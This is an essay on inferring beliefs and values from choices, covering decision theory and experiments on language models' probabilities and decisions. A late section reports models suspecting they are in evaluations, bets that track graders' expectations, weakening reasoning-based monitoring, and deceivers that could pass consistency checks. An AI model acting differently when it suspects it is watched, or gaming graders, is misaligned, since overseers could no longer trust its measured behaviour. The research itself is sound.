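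The zero and the unit of the utility scale are still arbitrary, so the observer can compare gaps in utility for one agent but not between agents. If a weekend in Cardiff has a utility of 0.6 for one person and 0.3 for another, the first person may still want it less. The observer must also assume that the agent is trying to get what it wants, because an agent with reversed values that always chose what it wanted least would make the same choices.

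### Caution about money and caution about risk

Now suppose the observer doesn't know whether the agent maximises expected utility. The agent finds a half chance of £100, otherwise nothing, exactly as good as £25 for certain. One explanation is that its utility is the square root of the money, so £100 has a utility of 10 and £25 a utility of 5. Another is that it values every pound equally but squares its probabilities, as the cautious agent in earlier examples did, so a half chance counts as a quarter, and a quarter of £100 is £25.

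The table shows the certain sum that each kind of agent would find exactly as good as the bet.

| Bet | Square-root utility, φ(P) = P | Utility equal to money, φ(P) = P² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | £25 | £25 |
| 30% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | £9 | £9 |
| 50% chance of £400, otherwise nothing | £100 | £100 |
| 50% chance of £100, otherwise £36 | £64 | £52 |

The agents agree on every bet whose lower prize is nothing, because (P√b)² is the same as P²b. An observer could ask a thousand questions of this kind and learn nothing about which explanation is right. They part as soon as the loser gets something too. For a bet that pays b with probability P and w otherwise, the square-root agent's figure is higher by

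2P(1 − P)·√w·(√b − √w).

The difference between the two agents' valuations is zero when w is zero and largest when P is 1/2 and w is a quarter of b. With a top prize of £100, the question that best distinguishes the agents is therefore an equal chance of £25 or £100, which the square-root agent values at £56.25 and the squaring agent at £43.75.

Many other explanations fit the first three rows. If utility is money to the power a, a weighting function of P to the power 2a always fits them. With a = 2, each extra pound is worth more to the agent than the last, but the agent gives so little weight to the chance of the higher prize that it behaves just like the others when the lower prize is nothing. It would value the bet in the last row at about £43.

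The agent wants different things under these explanations. The square-root agent gains as much from its first £25 as from the next £75, while the squaring agent gains three times as much from the £75. An observer who, for convenience, set the losing prize to £0 in every question could be wrong about what the agent wants without ever seeing an inconsistent answer.

### Measuring the attitude to risk

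In *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, Neth (2019) shows how to find the weighting function when the observer already knows the utilities. The method applies to agents, such as the squaring agent, that follow *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The weighting function must rise continuously from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one.

In Neth's example, Bob values money linearly and thinks a coin is fair, but will pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Ramsey's ratio would give Bob a credence of 0.1 in heads. Neth avoids this by starting with a lottery of n tickets that Bob treats as equally likely. If m is the certain prize that he finds exactly as good as a bet on k of them,

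φ(k/n) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

For Bob, φ(1/2) is 0.1. Repeating this for every fraction determines the whole function, because φ is continuous. The observer can then infer Bob's credences from his other bets. If he will also pay exactly 10 cents for a dollar bet on rain, his credence in rain is 1/2. The observer could instead compare rain directly with lottery tickets, as in Neth's later theorem, but would still need φ to predict what Bob will pay.

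Neth describes having to know the utilities in advance as a limitation and hopes to remove it. In a footnote, Neth mentions a condition from Buchak's work that avoids this requirement by comparing differences in utility. The comparisons keep the event and the order of the prizes the same, so the weights cancel.

For example, an experimenter can find the prize x that makes the agent indifferent between a coin toss paying x on heads and nothing on tails, and one paying £36 on heads and £16 on tails. The experimenter can then find the prize y that makes the agent indifferent between a toss paying y on heads and nothing on tails, and one paying x on heads and £16 on tails. In both comparisons, the increase in the heads prize makes up for losing £16 on tails. The steps from £36 to x and from x to y must therefore be equal in utility, whatever weight the agent gives to heads.

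The square-root agent answers £100 and £196, which are steps of £64 and £96. Because the steps grow, each extra pound must be worth less to this agent than the one before. The squaring agent answers £84 and £132, which are two equal steps of £48, so it values every pound the same. Once the utilities are known, Neth's formula gives φ(1/2) = 1/2 for the square-root agent and 1/4 for the squaring agent.

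All this assumes that the agent follows Buchak's theory. The observer can test that by repeating the measurement with sums other than £16, which should give consistent utilities if the assumption holds. But no test of this kind shows whether φ belongs with the agent's values or with its mistakes, because the agent makes the same choices either way. For example, the squaring agent will take £30 for certain over a half chance of £100. A helper who thinks this caution is reasonable should let it do so, while one who thinks it is an error should steer it towards the gamble, which is worth £50 on average. Buchak thinks such attitudes can be rational, and Neth takes no side.

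### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows what an agent wants can try to infer its beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assuming that a server wants to win the game. Each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. The researchers used volunteers' records of hard-court matches between six former world number ones, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves for each of ten pairings.

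The beliefs to be estimated were how likely the server thought they were to land each kind of serve, and to win the rally if it landed. These beliefs could vary with the side of the court, whether the serve was a first or second serve, and whether the previous first serve to that side had gone in the same direction. Describing them took 32 numbers, and a further number described the size of random influences on the server's choices.

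The researchers had to assume how far ahead the server plans, as well as what his goal is. They tried three versions, in which the server maximises his chance of winning the game, the current point, or the current serve. The choice of version considerably changes the beliefs inferred from his serves. If Andy Murray plans for the whole game, his serves to Novak Djokovic imply beliefs that would give him a 58% chance of winning a service game. If he thinks only about the current point, they imply 72%, which is also how often he won.

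Planning for the current point fitted best in four of the ten pairings, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the game in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves that did not assume that servers chose well fitted better than all three.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' mistakes come mainly from wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and that the players choose nearly as well as those beliefs allow. The mistakes seem to lose them many games. Rafael Nadal won about 71% of his service games against Djokovic, and would have won about 92% with the best choice of serve directions, as long as Djokovic didn't notice and adapt.

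I trust the finding that the serves were not optimal more than the explanation for it. When the goal is fixed and the server is assumed to choose well, there is little besides wrong beliefs to explain a mistake. A player who knew the right odds but didn't act on them could look misinformed. The estimates are also based on both the directions and the results of the serves, so they are a compromise between what the player seemed to believe and what happened. Serve directions alone would fit a wider range of beliefs. On a second serve, for instance, a player who expects to land 80% of serves and win 60% of the rallies that follow expects the same chance of winning the point as one who expects to land 60% and win 80%.

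Even a player's choice can be hard to identify. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), an experiment with college players, the targets that players named were more aggressive than the best targets for them. Their serves centred on points further inside the court, much closer to the best targets. An observer who treated the named targets as the choices would think the players were badly overconfident, while one who looked at where the balls landed would think they judged their own accuracy quite well.

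### Feedback from someone who is mistaken

Developers often train AI systems on how people rate the systems' behaviour, and a rating depends on what the person thinks the system did. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera instead, and evaluators who watched the video approved because they thought it had succeeded. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as approval of the behaviour the person believed they saw, so that approval of the hovering hand counts as evidence that people like grasping.

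In one model, a person cares about certain features of a behaviour. The person's rating of the behaviour is the sum of each feature's value to them, multiplied by how strongly they believe the feature is present. The behaviour's real worth to them is the same sum, calculated with how strongly each feature is actually present. In one example, a child rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
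|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying the second story's features and rating by three gives a story with a rating of 3 that differs from the fourth only in having one more unit of moral lessons. Since the fourth has a rating of 4, a moral lesson must be worth −1 to the child. The other ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how the child would rate any story with these features.

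How a person values a feature can't be recovered from their choices if the feature never enters their beliefs. Suppose a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The ratings would be the same whether the reviewer hated security holes or loved them, so a system trained on these ratings could end up producing security holes on purpose. An observer who didn't realise that the reviewer had missed the hole would conclude from the ratings that the reviewer doesn't mind security holes. Adding one piece of code with a hole that the reviewer notices solves the problem, even though the reviewer still misses the first one.

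Lang and Forré prove a general version. An observer can't distinguish two sets of values if both produce the same ratings for every sample. The ambiguity is harmless if both also give the same real worth for every possible behaviour. One way to guarantee this is to choose samples whose believed features can be added and subtracted, in suitable proportions, to give the actual features of every possible behaviour. Prior knowledge can replace some of the samples. If the observer knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the third story would be unnecessary.

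The main results assume that people can give exact numerical ratings and that the observer already knows a lot, namely the relevant features and what the person believes about them. Anyone can be described with a single feature, "goodness", but knowing how much goodness they see in each behaviour would amount to knowing their values already. Lang and Forré suggest replacing the exact list of features with the internal representations of a large AI model. This would work if the person's own features were weighted sums of the model's, and if the ratings still left no ambiguity among the model's many features. They have not tested this proposal.

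### Costs inferred from language models' diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred language models' values from their stated beliefs and their decisions. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, they asked a model for the probability that the patient was ill and, separately, for a decision to answer "ill", answer "not ill" or defer.

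Yamin and colleagues then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If p is the probability of illness, a diagnosis of "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and "not ill" has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed illness. Deferring has a fixed cost. Suppose a missed illness costs four times as much as a false alarm, and deferring costs half as much as a false alarm. The best decision is then "not ill" below a probability of 0.125, "ill" above 0.5, and "defer" in between. An observer who knows the probabilities at which the decisions change can therefore calculate the cost ratios. Yamin and colleagues used the softmax rule to allow for inconsistent decisions.

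The table shows how often each model's decision was the cheapest one, given its stated probability and three sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt included its stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
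| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, usually exaggerating how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The fitted costs did better, but some of this success was easy to achieve because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferral explains perfectly. These decisions provide very little evidence of how a model would trade a missed illness against a false alarm.

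Yamin and colleagues also tested whether beliefs and costs could be changed separately. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its fitted costs in the right direction, and the resulting benefit had a correlation of 0.56 with the benefit the fitted costs had predicted. The correlation rose to 0.91 with costs fitted to the new decisions, but those were the same decisions the costs were meant to predict.

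Giving a model the correct probabilities should have changed only its beliefs, but the models also began to act as if deferring were less desirable. As a result, the predicted and actual benefits had a correlation of −0.26. This makes it difficult to treat the preferences implied by a language model's choices as stable values, since mentioning a probability changed them.

The cost estimates depend on the model acting on the probabilities it states, which is a separate question. Random errors hardly mattered in the researchers' test, where adding noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. A consistent difference between the probabilities a model states and those it acts on would be more serious, and adding random noise can't simulate it.

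The estimates also assume that the models don't distort probabilities, and the diagnoses are badly suited to checking this. A correct diagnosis always has zero loss, so every gamble has one outcome fixed at zero, as in the bets that couldn't separate the square-root agent from the squaring one. Suppose a model stops deferring and answers "ill" when the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.2. If it minimises expected loss, the loss from deferring is 0.2 times the loss from a false alarm. If it squares the chance of an error, the ratio is 0.04. Decisions that involved two different bad outcomes, such as a mild and a serious side effect, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

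### How closely choices follow expected utility

Yamin and colleagues fix the amount of randomness in the softmax rule and let the sizes of the costs vary. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead fixes the ends of the utility scale and estimates a sensitivity, α. This is 1/σ in the earlier softmax formula, so a higher α means more reliable choices. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, an agent with α = 10 chooses the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with α = 50 does so more than 99% of the time.

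Helzner tested the method on simulated agents whose beliefs, utilities and sensitivity were known. Choices between uncertain options gave good estimates of sensitivity (α) but revealed little about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. With unlimited data, adding lotteries with known probabilities determines the utilities. With a realistic number of choices, replacing some of them with lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%.

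Helzner also applied the method to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each chose which insurance claims to pass on for review and made bets on urns like Ellsberg's, at several settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Temperature clearly affected α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The results don't show which model is more rational, because Helzner supports comparisons only within one design. The method also assumes that the agent is at least trying to maximise expected utility, so a model that steadily avoided urns with unknown contents, as many people do, might just look erratic.

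The disappointing result for lotteries may be partly due to which lotteries the simulated agents faced. If a weekend in Cardiff has a utility of 0.6, nearly any agent will prefer it to a 10% chance of the best prize, so the observer learns little from that choice. The observer would learn far more by offering chances close to 60%, but has to use the agent's earlier answers to find that range. Helzner leaves the design of more informative lotteries to future work.

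## Whether language models' choices meet the theorem's conditions

A language model can state a probability as well as make choices. If the stated probability were the credence behind its choices, researchers wouldn't need to infer that credence from bets. But the stated probability might be unconnected to anything else the model does. Most experiments on language models' beliefs therefore test whether a model's statements are consistent with its choices. They provide only indirect evidence about whether those choices would satisfy Neth's axioms.

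### Whether the stated probability contains everything the decision uses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran such a test on the four medical problems and four models they later used to infer costs. They used 200 patients for each problem and repeated each question five times. They asked the models for the probability of illness in one conversation and for a diagnosis or a decision to defer in another, so that the stated probability could not influence the decision.

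Their main condition is *sufficiency*. Once an observer knows the stated probability, the model's decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill, so the stated probability matches the overall rate. The model answers "ill" for 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and "not ill" for the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The illness rate is then 50% in the first group and about 17% in the second. Sufficiency fails because the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

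A model can meet the condition even if its stated probabilities are inaccurate. A model that gave all 100 patients an 80% chance of being ill would be badly wrong, but it would meet the condition if its decisions separated the ill from the healthy no better than those probabilities did.

Yamin and colleagues also require the model's decisions to change consistently with the stated probability of illness. If "ill" and "not ill" were the only answers, the model would have to answer "ill" more often as the probability rose. Because the model can also defer, they give each decision a weight that represents how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average weight of the model's decisions must rise with the probability. The model passes if any set of weights meets this condition, so the test requires almost no assumptions about the model's values.

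Their Proposition 5 shows what the two conditions amount to. Together, they hold exactly when some nearly rational agent could have the stated probabilities as its real credences and still behave as the model does. "Nearly rational" means that the agent chooses how often to take each decision so as to maximise

Σ q(a)·EU(a) − C(q),

where q(a) is the probability of taking decision a, EU(a) is its expected utility, and C is a convex function that makes some mixtures of decisions more costly than others. One choice of C gives the softmax rule. If either condition fails, no agent of this kind fits, whatever its utilities are.

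The proposition depends on the normative assumption that the agent's utility may depend on its decision and the patient's health, but not on the description of the patient. Without this assumption, every model would pass, because the agent could value giving whatever answer it gives to each description, like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy robot. Even with the assumption, passing doesn't prove that a model is sincere, and Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated deceiver could meet both conditions.

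Sufficiency failed for all 16 combinations of model and problem. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a separate program to predict illness from the stated probability, then gave it the decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the program's squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The average reduction was 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Decisions still mostly followed the stated probabilities. They rose steadily with the probability in nine combinations and were compatible with rising or staying level in six more. Only Llama's decisions about fever moved slightly in the wrong direction.

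These failures don't show that the models lack settled credences. A model with credences of 0.28 for one patient and 0.32 for another might round both to 30% when reporting them, yet give the patients different diagnoses because its threshold is 0.3. Random variation has a similar effect, because the model reasons afresh in each conversation and may reach a slightly different view.

The models' stated probabilities were also inconsistent with each other. If a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a patient exercises, a 10% chance of illness if they do and a 40% chance if they don't, its overall probability of illness should be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. The models usually missed such totals by more than a standard statistical program trained on the real data did, and no model was consistently best. These errors don't by themselves violate *Alternative Prize*, which concerns only how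 events rank by probability. For example, squaring every probability would make the totals wrong but leave the ranking unchanged.

### One decision under several descriptions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for rounding and random variation by treating every answer a model gives about a case as an imperfect sign of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They measure how well that number predicts the model's other answers.

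Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three areas. They had to decide whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player was a werewolf in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher on average. Each case came with 16 prompts, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a decision.

The hidden number correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of answers for the most capable models, but did much worse for weak models. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined for the best models, and adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions. Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for the hidden number, the capable models' decisions contained little further information about the true outcome. This supports the view that sufficiency fails partly because a stated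 probability is a noisy measurement, although the models and most of the tasks were different.

Twelve of the decision prompts described the stakes in three ways that should lead an expected utility maximiser to the same choice. The table gives the versions for a threshold of 20%.

| Framing | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
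| Costs | Failing to screen a patient with the disease costs four times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |

Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not act. Of the three models whose results they show, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the intended thresholds in every framing. Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B were further off, and weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing.

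Framing effects could be a serious problem for Neth's theorem. Its axioms concern preferences between acts, and an act is defined only by its outcome in each state. If a model accepts a bet under one description and declines the same bet under another, it has no definite preference for the axioms to apply to. The credence an observer inferred from the model's choices would then depend on the wording.

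However, the three framings aren't quite descriptions of the same act. Accepting the bet leads to 4 or −1, and declining leads to 0. Under the costs framing, screening leads to 0 or −1, and not screening leads to −4 or 0. The difference between the two options is the same in each state, which is all that matters to an expected utility maximiser. It isn't all that matters to the cautious agent that squares its probabilities. If its credence in disease is P, it accepts the bet when

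−1 + 5P² > 0,

which means when P is above about 0.45. It screens the patient when

−1 + P² > −4 + 4(1 − P)²,

which means when P is above about 0.13. So this agent's thresholds differ between framings even though its credence and its attitude to risk stay the same. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible explanation for the betting results. Neth's theorem could still apply to a model like this, because test acts never require it to weigh prizes of different sizes. Rewording a single bet without changing any of the payoffs would be a better test of whether its preferences are well defined.

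The theorem also needs the agent's beliefs to stay the same while the observer collects the bets. An experimenter can offer a language model each bet in a new conversation, so that no offer influences the next, but the model may then reason to a different credence each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Bets from separate conversations may therefore reflect different credences. The experimenter can avoid this by letting the model reason once and then offering every bet from that same point, which is impossible with a human subject.

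### Bets on the model's own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write computer programs. A correct program earned a notional $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could fulfill half of the contracts overall. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and either accepted or declined.

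All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested were overconfident. Their average stated chance of success stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. Overconfidence alone does not violate Neth's axioms, which require consistency rather than accuracy, so an observer can measure a mistaken credence as easily as a correct one.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances. Nearly all the decisions fitted a threshold, with the model accepting contracts above it and declining those below. The researchers also worked out a utility function for each model and found that it always rose with money, as it should for a rational agent. But that second check could not have failed. If p is the threshold when the model has w dollars, then

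p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w),

so the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. This is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the calculated utility must rise whatever the model does. Only the thresholds are real evidence of rationality. They are weaker evidence than they look, because the model gave its probability and its decision in the same line of text and could easily make them match.

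Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the contracts, although its stated chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of strong risk aversion. The model may instead have become less confident than its stated chances suggested. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and this may have affected its decisions more than it affected the chances it stated.

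A different choice could help separate these explanations. Suppose the model says it has an 80% chance of success. An experimenter could ask it to write the program either way, but let it choose whether its dollar depends on the program or on a lottery with a 60% chance of winning. Both options have the same two prizes, so even a very cautious agent with a credence of 0.8 should choose the program. A model that chose the lottery would probably be less confident than it claimed. But success depends partly on the model's effort, whereas Savage's states are outside the agent's control.

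### The missing experiment

That choice is a comparison between test acts, which none of the experiments above includes. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) writes that tests of whether language models' choices fit subjective expected utility "appear not to exist". No published experiment on an AI system seems to have tested Neth's axioms directly either. The closest evidence suggests that language models may violate *Alternative Prize*. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which language models showed ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid unknown probabilities. If this leads a model to make both of Ellsberg's choices, no probability function can match its bets.

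The experiment would cost little to run. Suppose exactly one of four teams, A, B, C and D, will win a tournament. The table gives an example of what each rationality axiom requires of a model that would rather bet on A than on B.

| Axiom | What the model must also do |
|---|---|
| Restricted Ordering | If it would rather bet on B than on C, bet on A rather than C |
| Outcome Independence | Bet on A rather than B when the prize is $1,000 instead of $10 |
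| Certain Prize | Like $10 for certain at least as much as $10 if A wins |
| Alternative Prize | Bet on "A or C" rather than "B or C" |

With four teams, there are 16 events to bet on, including the impossible one and the certain one, which gives 120 pairs of bets. In 65 of these pairs, one bet wins whenever a second bet does, so the model should never strictly prefer the second. Another 25 pairs compare events that have no team in common, such as A and "B or C". The remaining 30 add the same one or two teams to both sides of one of those 25 comparisons, which should not change the model's answer. Asking about every pair in both orders and with two pairs of prizes would take 480 questions. If a model passed, at least one probability function would match its ranking of the events, because a ranking that passes these tests but matches no probability function, like the one Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg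 found, needs at least five states. Bets on coin tosses could then narrow down the probabilities.

It is less clear what to offer as a prize. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider this kind of bet, where the choice is between a dollar if one thing is true and a dollar if another is. They think it doesn't work for language models, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about money even if they could. In Neth's terms, they doubt *Non-Degeneracy*. A model could still bet in a perfectly orderly way because it had learned from its training data how people bet, much like the monk who bets by a friend's manual.

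Success at an ordinary task may be a better prize. Suppose a model is looking for a bug and has time to search only one of two equally long files. It finds the bug if it picks the right file and fails otherwise, so it is choosing between two test acts with the same prizes. The observer still has to assume that the model is trying to find the bug, but this is more plausible than assuming that it wants ten imaginary dollars.

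### Coherence as a training target

Andrews suggests using representation theorems to train models as well as to test them. Savage's axioms are hard to check because they cover every conceivable comparison, but economists have found conditions that apply to a limited set of choices. Those choices fit the theory if and only if they meet the conditions. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers, since the conditions concern only whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

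The simplest example uses a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.5. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay $1, so the model loses 10 cents whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that a guaranteed loss like this is impossible if and only if some probability function matches the stated numbers. The size of the loss can serve as a penalty in training.

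Andrews also describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that is closer to Savage's theorem. The model divides a budget between assets that each pay out in only one state, at several sets of prices. The test checks whether all its purchases could be explained by one probability function and one utility function in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. Passing requires more than Neth does, since an agent that distorts probabilities may fail even though its test acts would reveal its credences correctly.

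A penalty for incoherence doesn't favour the probabilities the model started with. In the weather example, the penalty disappears whether the model changes its numbers to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.01 and 0.99. Andrews stresses that a fully coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the model's own beliefs. They tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 datasets, with questions such as whether a student would drop out. For each case, they asked the model for a probability five times and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they added a penalty for each kind of mistake and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used five sets of penalties and eight ways of describing them.

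Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they gave in the same answer. The probabilities also changed once costs appeared, by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence was the same. If a model's credences really change this way, it may rank events differently when the prizes change, which would violate *Outcome Independence*. The models also rarely noticed when a cost was missing, so an observer who recorded a decision in such a case might record a preference that didn't exist.

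The researchers then trained each model to repeat its earlier average probability and take the decision that followed from it. Training on short answers reduced the shift in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decisions improved too, but less when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. When the training data left out a whole type of description, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Training on written reasoning worked better overall, and for three of the larger models, fewer than 2% of decisions on familiar descriptions contradicted the stated probability.

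It is unclear whether this training exposed the models' beliefs or created them. The probabilities came from the models, so the researchers weren't teaching them what to think about students. But if a model's five answers were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its target would be 0.3, a number it had never given. Training would then create a settled opinion from scattered answers. In the weakest models, training seems to have created most of the connection between probabilities and decisions. Three stronger models already contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions when they wrote out their reasoning, so training had less to add.

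Training for coherence also makes coherence weaker evidence. If a developer has rewarded a model for making its bets match its statements, a match may show only that the training worked. The model could still act on different credences in situations unlike those in training, as the poor results on unfamiliar descriptions suggest.

### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments are tests, and capable models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how likely the model thought that was.

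A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the credences an observer infers if the model values prizes less in a test, as in the earlier example where a credence of 0.9 looked like 0.47. Suspicion can also change what the model thinks it is betting on. The belief that the experimenter will pay only for the expected ticket was strange in the urn example, but it is sensible in an evaluation, where graders often compare answers with the ones they expect.

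Even a mild suspicion about the grader could make a model's bets misrepresent its beliefs. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that a ball is red, 0.5 that it is black, and 0.3 that the grader will ignore the ball and reward a bet on red. Its chance of winning is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 with red and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with black, so it bets on red although it thinks black is much more likely. If the model makes similar guesses about what graders expect for every event, its bets could satisfy all the axioms and still reveal mainly its opinion of the graders.

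An experimenter could compare the bets a model makes when it mentions a possible test with those it makes when it doesn't. But if the 96% figure applied to 500 bets, the model would mention a test in all but 20. A model may also suspect a test without writing this down. Evaluators often monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, and the AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening. Choices in ordinary work, such as which file to search for a bug, would probably arouse less suspicion than bets on coloured balls.

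### Evidence from inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for beliefs inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number in its calculations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that takes some of these numbers while the model processes a sentence and tries to work out whether the model treats the sentence as true. They propose four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

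- *Accuracy*: what the probe finds should mostly be correct on subjects the model ought to know about.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and probability, and should not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same method should work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

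All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. Work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provides some evidence against uniformity, as it suggests that models may represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences.

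Use is the criterion closest to Neth's premise that an agent bets on what it thinks likely. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and watching the output. In an example Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. Researchers then alter the model's internal numbers so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

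The same method could rule out some of the strange explanations of the urn bets. Suppose researchers find a representation that becomes stronger when a model sees evidence for red, and they strengthen it artificially. A model that bets on the colour it thinks likely should then switch to the red ticket, while one that simply likes black tickets should keep taking them. Accuracy connects the representation to evidence and use connects it to choice, much as Lewis's principles did for Karl's beliefs. This still assumes that a state with both connections is a belief, but that is easier to accept than an assumption about bets alone.

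Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal evidence partly because language models' behaviour was limited in 2024, when they wrote that models did no long-term planning. That reason is now out of date. The AI Security Institute describes systems that work through long tasks with growing autonomy, and in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, one hidden number predicts much of what strong models decide. It is still doubtful, however, whether a model wants the prize.

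Behaviour can also help researchers build better probes. Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes need examples that people have labelled true or false, so they may find what is true instead of what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder argue that behavioural tests can specify what researchers should look for inside a model. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict the degree of belief inferred from a model's choices, including its mistakes. Altering the representation the probe finds would then show whether the model's choices depend on it.

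A probe might even help when prizes are worth less to the model in a test. The bets in the earlier example could come from a model that assigns a very high probability to being in a test and discounts prizes there, or from one that assigns a low probability and values those prizes more. A rough internal measure of the probability would be enough to tell these apart. Developers know which conversations are tests, so they have plenty of examples for training the probe. However, the probe might learn to recognise tests from details that don't affect the model's own belief about whether it is in one. Researchers could check for this by altering the representation the probe reads and seeing whether the model becomes more willing to bet that it is in a test.
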